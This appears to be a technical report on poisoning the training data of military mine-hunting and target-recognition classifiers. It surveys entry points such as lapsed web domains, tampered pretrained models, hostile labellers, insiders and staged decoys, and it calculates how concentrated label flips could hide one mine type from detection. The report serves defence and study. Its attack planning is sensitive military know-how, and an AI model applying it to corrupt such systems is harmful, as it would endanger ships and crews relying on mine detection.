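# Data poisoning of military seabed and object classifiers: mechanisms, failures and defences

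## How military seabed and object classifiers are trained and used

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model later behaves. It matters to militaries because they increasingly use such models to search images of the seabed and the ground. Some of these models find objects, such as a mine on the seafloor, a ship in a harbour or a vehicle in a satellite photograph. Others label each stretch of seafloor as flat sand, ripples or marine growth.

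A classifier is a trained model that assigns an image, or part of one, to a class such as "mine-like" or "background". An object detector also locates the object within a larger image. Automatic target recognition is software that finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data. A seabed classifier assigns areas of seafloor to classes, and mine hunters need its output because a mine that is obvious on flat sand can be hard to find among rocks or ripples.

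### How the sensors form an image

Water absorbs radio waves quickly and scatters light, so underwater vehicles rely mostly on sound, as Aubard, Madureira and colleagues explain in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024). An active sonar sends out a pulse and records the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to whatever reflected it, and the echo's strength sets the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the image. Side-scan sonar sends pulses to the left and right of a moving vehicle. Each pulse adds one line to the image, and the lines together make a strip map of the seafloor, usually with a blind gap directly beneath the vehicle.

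In a sonar image, a mine lying on the seabed appears as a bright highlight, where its near face returns a strong echo, and a dark shadow, where its body stops sound from reaching the seabed behind it. If the sonar is H metres above a flat seabed, and the shadow is L metres long and ends at a horizontal distance of R metres, then by similar triangles the object's height is H × L / R. For example, if the sonar is 10 metres up and a 2-metre shadow ends 40 metres away, the object is half a metre tall. A boulder of that height would cast a shadow of the same length, so height alone cannot distinguish it from a mine.

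Sonar designers have to trade range against detail, because low frequencies travel further and high frequencies resolve smaller features. Synthetic aperture sonar largely avoids this trade-off by combining many pings along the vehicle's path, as if a much longer instrument had recorded them. The images still contain grainy speckle, echoes that have bounced off the surface, and interference from other sonars and marine life. Aubard and colleagues add that images from different makes of sonar differ enough to cause errors in a model's output.

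An optical camera on a satellite or aircraft records reflected sunlight, usually in colour and from above, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar emits its own radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud. Its images have bright returns from metal edges and corners, radar shadows, and speckle much like that of sonar. Because of these differences, poisoning experiments on satellite photographs only suggest what poisoning might do to a classifier of sonar images.

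### From a sonar pass to a tested model

In *Exploring the impact of erroneous labels on synthetic aperture sonar classifier performance*, Gerg and Cowen describe each step from the sea trial to the tested model. NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation supplied their images, which came from MUSCLE, a synthetic aperture sonar system that gathered data between 2008 and 2018.

Processing turns sonar echoes into an image of the seabed. A detection program called Mondrian scans the image and cuts out a 335-by-335-pixel square, or chip, wherever something scores highly enough. Anything Mondrian misses never reaches the classifier. Before training, Gerg and Cowen sharpened the focus of the chips, kept only the echo strength, and compressed the brightness range.

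The chip also needs a label, here "target" or "background". During training, the network scores 32 chips at a time for how target-like each one is. An algorithm compares the scores with the labels and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. Gerg and Cowen repeated this process over the whole training set 150 times. They cropped the chips at random and flipped some of them, in the direction that keeps shadows pointing away from the sonar, to train the network on more varied images than the raw data contained.

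This procedure does not check the label against what is on the seabed, and an attacker who can change labels relies on that. If the cylinder's chip is labelled "background", each correction pushes the network towards classifying cylinders as background.

Gerg and Cowen trained and validated their network on images from the first five years of the collection. During training, they measured its error on a separate set of validation images and kept the version with the lowest error. They then tested that version on images from the last five years. Splitting the images by date is a harder test than shuffling them together, since the later surveys can include conditions absent from the training images.

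A model that passes its tests can be used after a mission, when navies have traditionally analysed sonar data, or on the underwater vehicle itself. The Pentagon's test office describes the first arrangement in DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)*, which says that operators of the US Navy's towed mine-hunting sonar can examine its recordings once the sonar and its uncrewed boat have returned to the ship or the shore. More recently, developers have begun to run models on the vehicle so that it can respond to an object while it is still in the area. An error then affects the vehicle's route as well as the map that people study afterwards.

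### Why true labels are scarce

Identifying a sonar contact with certainty requires sending divers and surface ships to inspect it. This is expensive, so analysts usually label contacts from the sonar image, sometimes with help from other sensors. Some background objects, which Gerg and Cowen call confusers, look like targets in sonar. An analyst who has only the image can mistake one for the other and has no easy way to discover the mistake.

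Sonar data are scarce, as are labels. Much sonar imagery is closed to outside researchers, and Aubard and colleagues note that a developer with too little data can pay for more surveys, simulate images or generate artificial ones. Public collections are growing, and they include *SCTD 3.0* (2026), a large set of sonar targets from real marine surveys. A developer may still rely heavily on data that others collected and labelled.

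Targets are rare in the NATO data. The training and validation set holds 27,748 images, of which 1,385 are targets, or one in 20. The test set holds 21,188 images with 639 targets, or about one in 33. These proportions overstate how common targets are on the real seabed, because Mondrian had already discarded the areas where nothing stood out. Gerg and Cowen used half of the first set for training and half for validation, so each network trained on roughly 690 targets.

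This imbalance makes accuracy a misleading measure, because a classifier that labelled every test image "background" would be right 97% of the time and find no mines.

### How testers measure performance and attacks

The U.S. Navy's aims for mine countermeasures, according to its budget papers, include better detection, fewer false alarms and less time spent on post-mission analysis. The first three measures below score a system's ordinary performance, and the last two describe an attack on it. The examples are invented, except for the training set size.

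| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | The share of real targets that a system finds | Testers lay 50 dummy mines and the system finds 45: 0.9 |
| False alarm density | The number of false detections per unit of area searched | 30 false detections in 6 square kilometres: 5 per square kilometre |
| AUROC | A score of how well a model ranks positives above negatives; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Two mines score 0.9 and 0.4; three rocks score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The mine outscores the rock in 5 of the 6 possible pairs: 0.83 |
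| Poisoning rate | The share of training examples that an attacker has corrupted | 69 false labels among 13,874 training images: 0.5% |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacked test inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker intended | An attacker wants 200 mine images to pass as background, and 180 do: 90% |

Several of these figures can mislead. AUROC, for example, does not depend on how rare targets are. If a classifier found 90% of the targets in the NATO test set and wrongly flagged 5% of the background, its AUROC would be about 0.92, which sounds good. But the classifier would produce some 1,030 false alarms alongside 575 real finds, and a navy would have to investigate all of them. Gerg and Cowen therefore also report a score based on precision, the share of flagged images that really are targets.

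A low poisoning rate can also hide a concentrated attack. The 69 false labels in the table are only 0.5% of the training images, but if all of them are on images of mines, the attacker has mislabelled a tenth of the mine images. Attack success rate needs to be compared with a clean model's miss rate. If an unpoisoned classifier would have missed 30 of the same 200 mines, the attack accounts for only 150 of the 180 misses.

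### Poisoning, evasion and honest error

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to fool a model without tampering with its training data, for instance by painting a pattern on a vehicle so that a classifier of aerial photographs misses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats evasion and poisoning as separate classes of attack. Evasion requires the attacker to prepare each object they want to hide, while poisoning happens before training and puts the same fault in every copy of the model.

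Some attacks require action both during training and after the model is in use. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first corrupts the training data so that the model fails when its input contains a chosen signal, called a trigger. The attacker then presents the trigger to the model in use. Without the trigger, the model can behave normally.

Honest labelling errors also corrupt training data. Tired or uncertain analysts make most of their mistakes on hard cases, such as a rock with a mine-like shadow, whereas an attacker can choose which labels to change and can put all of the changes on one type of mine. An auditor who finds a mine marked "background" cannot tell from the label alone whether the error was deliberate. Research on honest error therefore gives a first indication of what label flipping, which is poisoning that changes labels but not images, might do. The main public example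 for synthetic aperture sonar is an experiment by Gerg and Cowen, who deliberately corrupted labels to imitate honest mistakes, but it has no bearing on backdoors.

### Deployment in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz has been the most visible test of naval mine hunting in 2026. Iran said it had laid mines there after its war with the United States and Israel began in February. In late April the US Navy awarded the software company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million, as Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*. The contract expands Project AMMO, which aims to detect underwater mines faster with machine learning. Domino and its partners had already received $16.5 million to develop, deploy and retrain models for underwater vehicles, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

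Domino's software combines data from side-scan sonar and cameras, lets the Navy monitor how its models perform in the field, and sends out corrected versions. Domino says that teaching the vehicles' models to recognise a new mine used to take up to six months and now takes days. Defense Daily reported in *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* that the Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had demonstrated the same reduction in an exercise in autumn 2023. gCaptain reported that an official of that unit also credited the effort with halving the time it takes to search the seafloor for mines. Faster retraining is useful against an enemy who changes mines, but it also leaves less time to inspect the new training data.

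The extent to which these models helped clear the strait is not public. When Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, announced in August that the established shipping lanes were clear, he credited divers, Navy SEALs and air power. His remarks as quoted in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) do not mention AI. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*, by Stephen N R, gave a fuller account in September, citing the Financial Times. It reported that uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles with high-resolution sonar had searched the seabed for suspicious objects, and that divers or robotic craft had then destroyed the mines. It did not specify whether software or people had identified the suspicious objects in the sonar images.

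The operation also does not yield a probability of detection, because nobody outside Iran knows how many mines there were. The International Maritime Organization put the number in key shipping lanes at about 80, while analysts found no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's claims. After Cooper's announcement, maritime authorities still warned of drifting or uncharted mines. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on November 29 US forces destroyed an Iranian uncrewed boat that was trying to lay mines, and that Central Command said the main routes remained clear.

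Formal testing has not filled the gap. In March 2026 the Pentagon's test office said it could not judge the mine-hunting equipment of the Navy's littoral combat ships, because the Navy had supplied too little data on two helicopter-borne systems, one of which detects mines by laser. Military Times (2026) also quoted Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, who said the ships' systems had both overcounted and undercounted mines in trials in clear water off California. The Navy is still buying more equipment, and in November it ordered two remote mine-hunting modules for $53.9 million, according to Seapower Magazine's *Thales selected to deliver next-generation mine-hunting capability for the U.S. Navy* (2026).

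Onboard recognition software is now in commercial use. On November 17 Bedrock Ocean Exploration, a seabed survey company, announced that its underwater vehicles carry a model that detects and classifies objects in side-scan sonar images, including possible unexploded ordnance. According to the company's press release, Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), the model typically processes each survey line in less than a minute. When the vehicle surfaces, it sends each contact's position and sonar image ashore, where an expert accepts, rejects or annotates the contact while the vehicle is still on site. Bedrock trained the model on its own sonar data and open-source datasets, and continues to retrain it using the experts' decisions.

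## Where corrupted data can enter the training set

To poison a classifier, an attacker has to get corrupted examples into its training data or tamper with a model that the developer will build on. There are opportunities to do this both on the public internet and inside a navy's own archive.

| Stage | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker could change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
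| Open datasets | Control of a website that holds some of the images, or an account that can contribute | Images, and sometimes labels | The dataset's maintainers, if they compare files with the originals |
| Pretrained models | An account on a model-sharing site, or a way into the supplier's systems | The model's internal numbers | The buyer's testers, who rarely see the original training data |
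| Contracted labelling | A job as a labeller, or a labeller's password | Labels, and the boxes drawn around objects | Reviewers who label the same images again |
| Insiders | Ordinary working access to the archive | Images, labels and the choice of examples | Colleagues who review changes to the archive |
| Simulated data | Access to the simulator or its digital models of targets | Every image that the simulator produces | Sonar or radar specialists who compare the images with measurements |
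| Data from allies or vendors | Access to the partner's archive | Anything the partner contributes | Mainly the partner, who knows how the data were collected |
| Retraining on new missions | Access to the recordings or to the analysts' decisions | New images and their labels | Analysts, if they have time for a second look |

### Why militaries use other people's data

Militaries often have too few images of their own to train a classifier from scratch. In *AutoDetect*, a study of poisoned military object detectors from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write that doing without open datasets and pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. They lacked a suitable collection of military images for their own experiment, so they assembled one from material available online. It contains 1,456 optical images of civilian cars, military trucks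 and tanks, while COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 328,000. They then fine-tuned object detectors, training them further on the vehicle images after they had already learned from general photographs. A military project that works this way relies on outsiders for both the vehicle images and the data used to pretrain the model.

Sonar developers need a lot of data for each new target. SeeByte, which makes target recognition software for side-scan sonar, says on its product page *ATR System* that a well-tuned algorithm can require two to three thousand views of a target. Targets of different sizes need separate tuning, and the software works only with the sonar and settings it was tuned for. By comparison, Gerg and Cowen's synthetic aperture sonar networks each trained on only about 690 targets of all kinds. More data from sea would help, but Blanford and Williams note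 in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* that sea trials can be prohibitively expensive. Their paper examines simulation as a way to fill the gap.

### Web datasets that change after vetting

Many of the largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and developers download the pictures from those addresses themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the pictures can therefore change after the dataset's maintainers have checked them. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever registers a lapsed domain can put a new picture at the old address. The caption or label on the list stays the same, so the attacker controls only the image.

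The researchers examined ten datasets of photographs. For $60, they could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which hold hundreds of millions of images each. Even new datasets were vulnerable. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older datasets, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned an error message in place of each picture, so they did not poison any.

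Even a tiny share of corrupted images can be enough for some purposes. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with captions. The attack aimed to make the model misclassify one preselected picture, and it succeeded 60% of the time. Because it targeted only one picture, the result does not show how many images an attacker would need to corrupt to hide a whole type of mine from a sonar classifier.

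A related weakness affects datasets copied from sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia makes its official copies in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article just before it is copied. The copy then keeps the edit even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. The finding matters more for language models than for sonar or radar classifiers.

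After a warning from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, which lets a developer discard any file that has changed. The researchers also added this check as an option in the most popular download program. The check also rejects many harmless files, because websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A developer who applied the check strictly would have been left with a third of the dataset. Three large datasets released after the warning had no fingerprints.

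A navy that trains only on its own sonar recordings is exposed to lapsed domains only indirectly, if it starts from a pretrained model whose maker used a web dataset.

### Pretrained models

A pretrained model already responds to edges, textures and shapes, so a developer needs fewer military images to finish training it. The developer receives a file of numbers, usually without the data that produced them. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, call this supply chain a major vulnerability. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and third-party models it uses. The programme therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models, since a buyer often cannot see how the supplier trained them.

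*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes attackers uploading a model to a public site under a name almost identical to that of a trusted one. A more capable attacker could break into the server that holds the genuine model. Hershkovitz warns that a backdoor can pass to users who fine-tune the model, so a single corrupted file could affect many organisations. Most of the research behind this warning used photographs or text. It does not establish that a backdoor planted in a model trained on colour photographs would still work after a developer retrained the model on grey sonar images.

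### Labellers and insiders

Commercial developers often pay online workers to label images. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for hiring such workers, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that if 3% to 5% of workers were hostile, they could significantly alter a model. The first figure mostly reflects carelessness and the second is an extrapolation, so neither measures the risk at a defence contractor.

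Labellers working for an attacker can do more damage if they can choose which images they label. Suppose 5% of labellers work for an attacker, and the developer gives each image to three labellers at random and accepts the majority label. The attacker's labellers would outvote the honest ones on only about 0.7% of images. If they could choose their images, two of them could overturn the label on any image they both chose. Majority voting may offer less protection for sonar images, because relatively few people can interpret them. Where a single analyst labels each contact, that person's mistake or lie goes straight into the training set.

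An insider with access to the archive can change the images as well as the labels, and can delete inconvenient examples. Deletion is the hardest to spot by looking at the data, because every remaining image and label is genuine. An insider may also know which images the testers have set aside, and could corrupt those to match. Hershkovitz extends the category of insiders to people placed in a laboratory or contractor by a foreign intelligence service. The category also includes AI agents that collect and sort an organisation's data, because an attacker who compromised one could use its access as an insider would.

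### Simulated images

Simulation is attractive when a navy needs to recognise a mine it has never recorded. Blanford and Williams tested how closely simulated sonar images resemble measured ones, working in air because experiments there are cheaper and easier to control than underwater. They moved a loudspeaker and four microphones along a five-metre track to record echoes from plastic spheres about ten centimetres wide. They separately recorded a rough surface made of plastic pellets, then simulated both scenes.

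The researchers trained 14 small neural networks to decide whether each image was measured or simulated. They scored the realism of the simulation as −A log₂ A − (1 − A) log₂ (1 − A), where A is a network's AUROC. The score is 0 when the network separates the two kinds of image perfectly and 1 when it does no better than chance. For images of the rough surface alone, most scores were below 0.1 (an AUROC above about 0.987), so the networks could nearly always tell the two apart. They did worse when the researchers added a measured sphere to both kinds of background, which suggests that a more complex scene can mask flaws in a simulation.

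The experiment studied realism and did not involve an attacker, but it is relevant to poisoning. Even without malice, if a developer simulates most of the mines and records most of the backgrounds at sea, a network may learn to tell simulated images from recorded ones instead of learning to recognise mines. An attacker with access to the simulator could cause a more specific fault by altering the digital model of one target, which would change every image made from it while leaving all the labels correct. Differences from measured images would not prove tampering, because untampered simulations also differ from them.

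Satellite programmes face a similar problem. *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), an entry in SPARTA's catalogue of possible attacks on space systems, lists simulated scenes, scientific archives, and calibration and ground-truth products among the places where data could be poisoned. Engineers use calibration and ground-truth products to correct or check a sensor's measurements, so an error in them could affect many images at once. After training, operators would send the corrupted model to the spacecraft as a routine update.

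### Data from allies and vendors

A navy that receives sonar data from an ally can check that the files arrived intact, but this does not show whether the labels are correct. Checking an old label may mean finding the object again, which may have since moved, sunk into the mud or been destroyed. The navy has to rely on the ally's records of who identified the object and how.

A shared vendor can expose several navies to the same risk. SeeByte has supplied its software to the US, British, Dutch, Belgian, Australian and New Zealand navies. It trains algorithms on its customers' data and says it can do this only at its Edinburgh office. A single site is easier to guard, but an intruder there might be able to reach models for more than one navy. Customers can also add algorithms from other companies, each with its own training data and staff.

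Partners who do not want to exchange images can train a model jointly through federated learning. Each partner trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, who combines them. The other partners never see the images, so they cannot inspect them. Hershkovitz describes attacks in which one participant sends an exaggerated change that overrides everyone else's. In another version, several participants each contribute a fragment of a trigger, so no single contribution looks suspicious.

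### Staged scenes

An opponent can influence a training set without access to the defender's computers by arranging what the sensor will record. A survey of a contested strait will include any objects the opponent has put on the seabed, and a satellite will photograph whatever vehicles the opponent parks in the open. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an opponent might attach patterned patches to buildings or vehicles that it expects the defender to record.

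This gives the opponent control over the appearance of some objects, how often they occur and what surrounds them, but not over the labels, the images already in the archive or the developer's choice of recordings. That limits the opponent because many backdoors depend on wrong labels. IARPA, which ran the research programme on backdoors, gives an example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians and has learned to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. People wearing the patch in front of a camera would not produce that fault if analysts correctly labelled them as soldiers. The opponent would need someone to change the labels, or a scene convincing enough for the analysts to mislabel it.

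Sonar analysts often have only the sonar image to go on, so they may honestly record a decoy as a target if it has the highlight and shadow of a mine. Sonar does not record colour, so a painted pattern that shows up clearly in a photograph would leave no useful mark in a sonar image. An opponent would have to change an object's shape, material or position instead, and the result would have to remain recognisable from different directions and after months of marine growth.

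An attacker must also corrupt enough of the training data. In TNO's experiment with optical images, the researchers added a patch digitally and also changed the labels, which gave them more control than staging a scene would. When they corrupted 20% of the training images, the attack success rate did not exceed 10%. At 40% it reached 52%, but the detectors also did noticeably worse on clean images. They misclassified clean images into the attacker's chosen class about as often as patched ones, and sometimes more often, which suggests that the wrong labels caused many of the errors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that patches alone would be enough.

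A smaller number of staged objects could still matter if they all fell into a rare class. Suppose an opponent placed 50 decoys in an area, and analysts added one image of each to the NATO training set as a target. The decoys would make up about 0.4% of all the images but 7% of the target images. If the survey vehicle made several passes and produced more images of each decoy, both figures would rise. Cryptographic protection would not reveal the decoys, because the recordings are authentic. The analysts who label the survey and any divers who inspect the objects could notice them.

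### Retraining during a conflict

Staged scenes and hurried labels become more dangerous when a navy retrains its models on data it has just recorded. Domino Data Lab supplies the US Navy's retraining software. In an interview reported by Stone, its chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that if underwater vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to move to the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy could prepare them for Iranian mines "in a week rather than a year". Both this comparison and Domino's six-months-to-days figure come from the contractor, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment.

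The figures do not show how much of the old six-month schedule was spent checking data. Some may have been spent moving files or waiting for approvals, and cutting that time would do no harm. But a one-week cycle limits how much anyone can check. If a survey produced 5,000 labelled contacts and three analysts could each re-examine 200 a day, rechecking them all would take more than eight days. That would fit in the old schedule but not in a week.

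The analysts could instead check a random sample of 500. If an attacker had corrupted 50 of the labels, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If the attacker had corrupted only five, the sample would miss all of them 59% of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard against widespread corruption, but it would often miss a few well-chosen changes.

Retraining can preserve a model's existing errors too. Some systems, such as Bedrock's commercial survey software, learn from experts' decisions on contacts the model flagged. If the model misses an object, the expert may never see it, and the next training set will either leave it out or include it as background. A developer can counter this by having people search some of the raw imagery without the model's help, but that also takes time.

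Once someone notices a fault, a fast update shortens the time that vehicles spend using the faulty model, but the same channel would distribute a poisoned update just as quickly.

### The public record

Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning, none involving a military sensor. In the earliest, from 2016, Twitter users deliberately fed offensive material to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Tay was producing racist messages within 16 hours, and Microsoft shut it down. The attack depended on Tay learning directly from the public, with no one reviewing the material first.

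Two of the other cases are research demonstrations. In one, Carlini and colleagues studied web datasets and also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. In a dataset for which they had the original images, they found one domain whose new owner served different pictures, but only to show advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either. In the other, from 2018, researchers corrupted the training data of software that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. This changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, though no one received the altered doses.

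The Pravda network is a Russian-linked group of more than 180 websites that publish propaganda. Investigators found over 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Propagandists therefore got their material into a place where developers would collect it, but the links alone do not show how much any particular model changed as a result.

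Defence writers now discuss data poisoning as a weapon that militaries might use. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States could covertly corrupt the data that adversaries use to train military AI, for instance so that their drones misidentify American vehicles. The article is a proposal and does not report an operation. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, November 2026) also presents data corruption as a possible military strategy.

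A search of news reports and the web in December 2026 found no confirmed poisoning of a military model for sonar, radar or optical images. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it. A military that discovered poisoned data would have good reason to keep that secret, and one that saw only a few unexplained misses might attribute them to a difficult seabed or a poor image.

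## Wrong labels and how they shift a classifier

Label flipping, such as marking some mines as background, is the simplest form of poisoning. A short calculation predicts its effect on a classifier with plenty of training data. Experiments with sonar, radar, photographs and street noise show how far real networks depart from it.

### What a classifier learns from mislabelled targets

A classifier gives each image x a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes that score towards the share of similar images labelled "target". If the labels are correct, this share is η(x), the true probability that an image like x shows a target.

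Suppose that 80 of every 100 contacts with a particular look are mines, so that η(x) is 0.8. An attacker picks 26% of the mines in the training set at random and relabels them as background. About 21 of those 80 mines lose their label and 59 keep it, so the classifier learns a score of 0.59 where it should have learned 0.8. In general, if the attacker relabels a share r of the targets, the classifier learns

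(1 − r) · η(x)

This is a special case of a formula that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. Their formula also covers background mislabelled as targets and error rates that vary from image to image.

Developers commonly have a classifier report a target when its score exceeds one half. After the attack, (1 − r) · η(x) exceeds one half only if η(x) exceeds 1/(2(1 − r)). The table gives this cutoff for three values of r. It also covers a threshold of 0.2, which a navy might prefer because a missed mine does more harm than a false alarm. The last column applies each r to the NATO sonar training set, which has roughly 690 targets among 13,874 images.

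| Share of targets relabelled (r) | Highest possible score | True probability needed at a threshold of 0.5 | True probability needed at a threshold of 0.2 | Labels changed in the NATO training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 69 (0.5%) |
| 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 180 (1.3%) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | More than 1, which is impossible | 0.40 | 346 (2.5%) |

At r = 0.1, and with the usual threshold, the classifier loses only borderline contacts. At r = 0.26, it rejects a contact with a two-in-three chance of being a mine. At r = 0.5, even an unmistakable mine scores exactly one half, so the classifier reports nothing. Below r = 0.5, the damage depends on how recognisable the mines are. Relabelling a quarter of them loses few detections if nearly all are unmistakable, but far more if many are half buried or overgrown.

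### Why the ranking can survive

Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change their order. If half the targets are relabelled as non-targets, a contact with a true probability of 0.9 scores 0.45, and one with a true probability of 0.6 scores 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier reports neither, but it still ranks the likelier mine first. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so in theory it does not change, and a developer who checked only AUROC would see no problem.

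Lowering the threshold from one half to (1 − r)/2, or 0.37 when r is 0.26, restores every original decision. A developer who does not know r can find a suitable threshold by trying several on images with trustworthy labels.

Menon and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the ranking also stays the same with a more realistic pattern of error, in which labellers go wrong most often on ambiguous images and least often on clear ones. Decisions are more easily changed than the ranking. When errors are equally likely in both directions, an ideal classifier's decisions always stay the same only if the threshold is one half. If 10% of targets and 10% of background images carry the wrong label, a contact with a 0.125 probability of being a target gets a score of 0.2. A navy using 0.2 as its threshold would therefore investigate more false alarms.

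These proofs assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. A real network may have a few hundred mines to learn from, and it can memorise individual wrong labels, which disturbs the ranking as well.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, trained networks to detect a steel buoy in radar echoes from the sea off Yantai, China, after corrupting some of the training labels. They measured detection at a fixed false alarm rate of one in 10,000, so a uniform fall in the scores would not by itself have reduced detections. With standard training, detection still dropped markedly as random label errors increased. With a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels, detection fell much less until about half the labels were wrong, the point at which random labels in a two-class problem carry no information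 about what the radar recorded. Even this method did worse in rougher seas, where echoes from the waves masked the buoy.

### Errors concentrated on one object or seabed

An attacker who wants to hide a particular mine can concentrate the wrong labels on targets of its shape. Suppose that 100 of the roughly 690 targets in the NATO training set were cylinders, and that an attacker relabelled 60 of them as background, changing 0.4% of all the training labels. Spread over all the targets, those 60 changes would raise the true probability needed for a report only from 0.5 to 0.55. Concentrated on cylinders, they make r equal to 0.6 for that shape. Even an unmistakable cylinder then scores 0.4, below the 0.5 needed for a report, because most such objects in the training set are now labelled as background.

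Lowering the threshold no longer restores the original decisions. A rock that resembles another type of mine, with a true probability of 0.45, still scores 0.45, which is now higher than the score of an unmistakable cylinder. Any threshold low enough to flag the cylinder also flags the rock.

The attacker could instead relabel targets on one type of seabed. If 40 of the targets lay among sand ripples, relabelling 25 of them would lower the score of even an obvious mine on ripples to 0.38, without changing the score of the same mine on flat sand. Both examples assume that the network can tell cylinders from other shapes, or ripples from flat sand. If it cannot, the wrong labels affect all the targets and act more like random errors.

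Creating false alarms takes more work because there is so much background. Relabelling 346 random background images as targets affects only 2.6% of the background in the NATO training set, so a patch of plainly empty sand would score about 0.03. The attacker would have to relabel more than half of the images of one kind of rock to make the classifier report that rock as a mine.

Experiments outside sonar support the distinction between random and concentrated errors, although the size of the effect varies. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) calculates the error rate at which an ideal classifier breaks down. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, a classifier with ten classes can tolerate up to 90% errors. If all the errors in a class go to one other class, the limit is 50% for any number of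 classes. A classifier that separates mines from background has only two classes, so its limit is 50% in either case.

The researchers then trained small networks on artificial clusters of points. When the wrong labels fell mainly on the clearest examples, far from any boundary between classes, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% to 20% of labels wrong. An attacker can choose to mislabel these examples, which honest analysts rarely do. Where the errors fell mattered less on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. There the researchers used training methods meant to resist wrong labels, and based some errors on how each picture looked. With 20% of labels wrong, those errors lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points more than errors that depended only on a picture's class.

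Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification*, found a similar range in optical aerial and satellite images. With 10% of the training labels wrong, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on an aerial dataset with errors spread evenly over the classes, and by 5.5 points on a satellite dataset with errors concentrated on a few pairs of classes. Part of that gap is probably because the satellite dataset contains classes that are easier to confuse, such as pasture and other low vegetation.

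*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gave the attacker a particular group to hide, which none of these three experiments did. It used ordinary photographs, faces, tables and text. The attacker could add examples to the training set but could not see or change the existing ones. However, the attacker had similar data and could use it to find a group of images that a network treats as alike. With 126 poisoned examples, the researchers made a network misclassify 74% of one such group in CIFAR-10, while its accuracy on other pictures stayed close to that of a clean model. The misclassified pictures were unaltered, so the attacker did not need to change anything once the model was in use.

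That result is among the researchers' best, and some groups are much harder to attack than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites earlier experiments on ten groups in census records, in which the loss of accuracy differed between groups by as much as 44%. Types of mine may also differ. A type that looks like no other object might still be detected after a number of wrong labels that would hide a type resembling a common rock.

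### Label errors in synthetic aperture sonar

Gerg and Cowen trained six networks on NATO's synthetic aperture sonar images: DenseNet121, EfficientNetV2M, MobileNetV3Small, ResNetRS152, ConvNeXtSmall and the image-reading part of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures. They corrupted the training labels at levels from −50% to +50% in steps of 10 points, where 0% meant no corruption.

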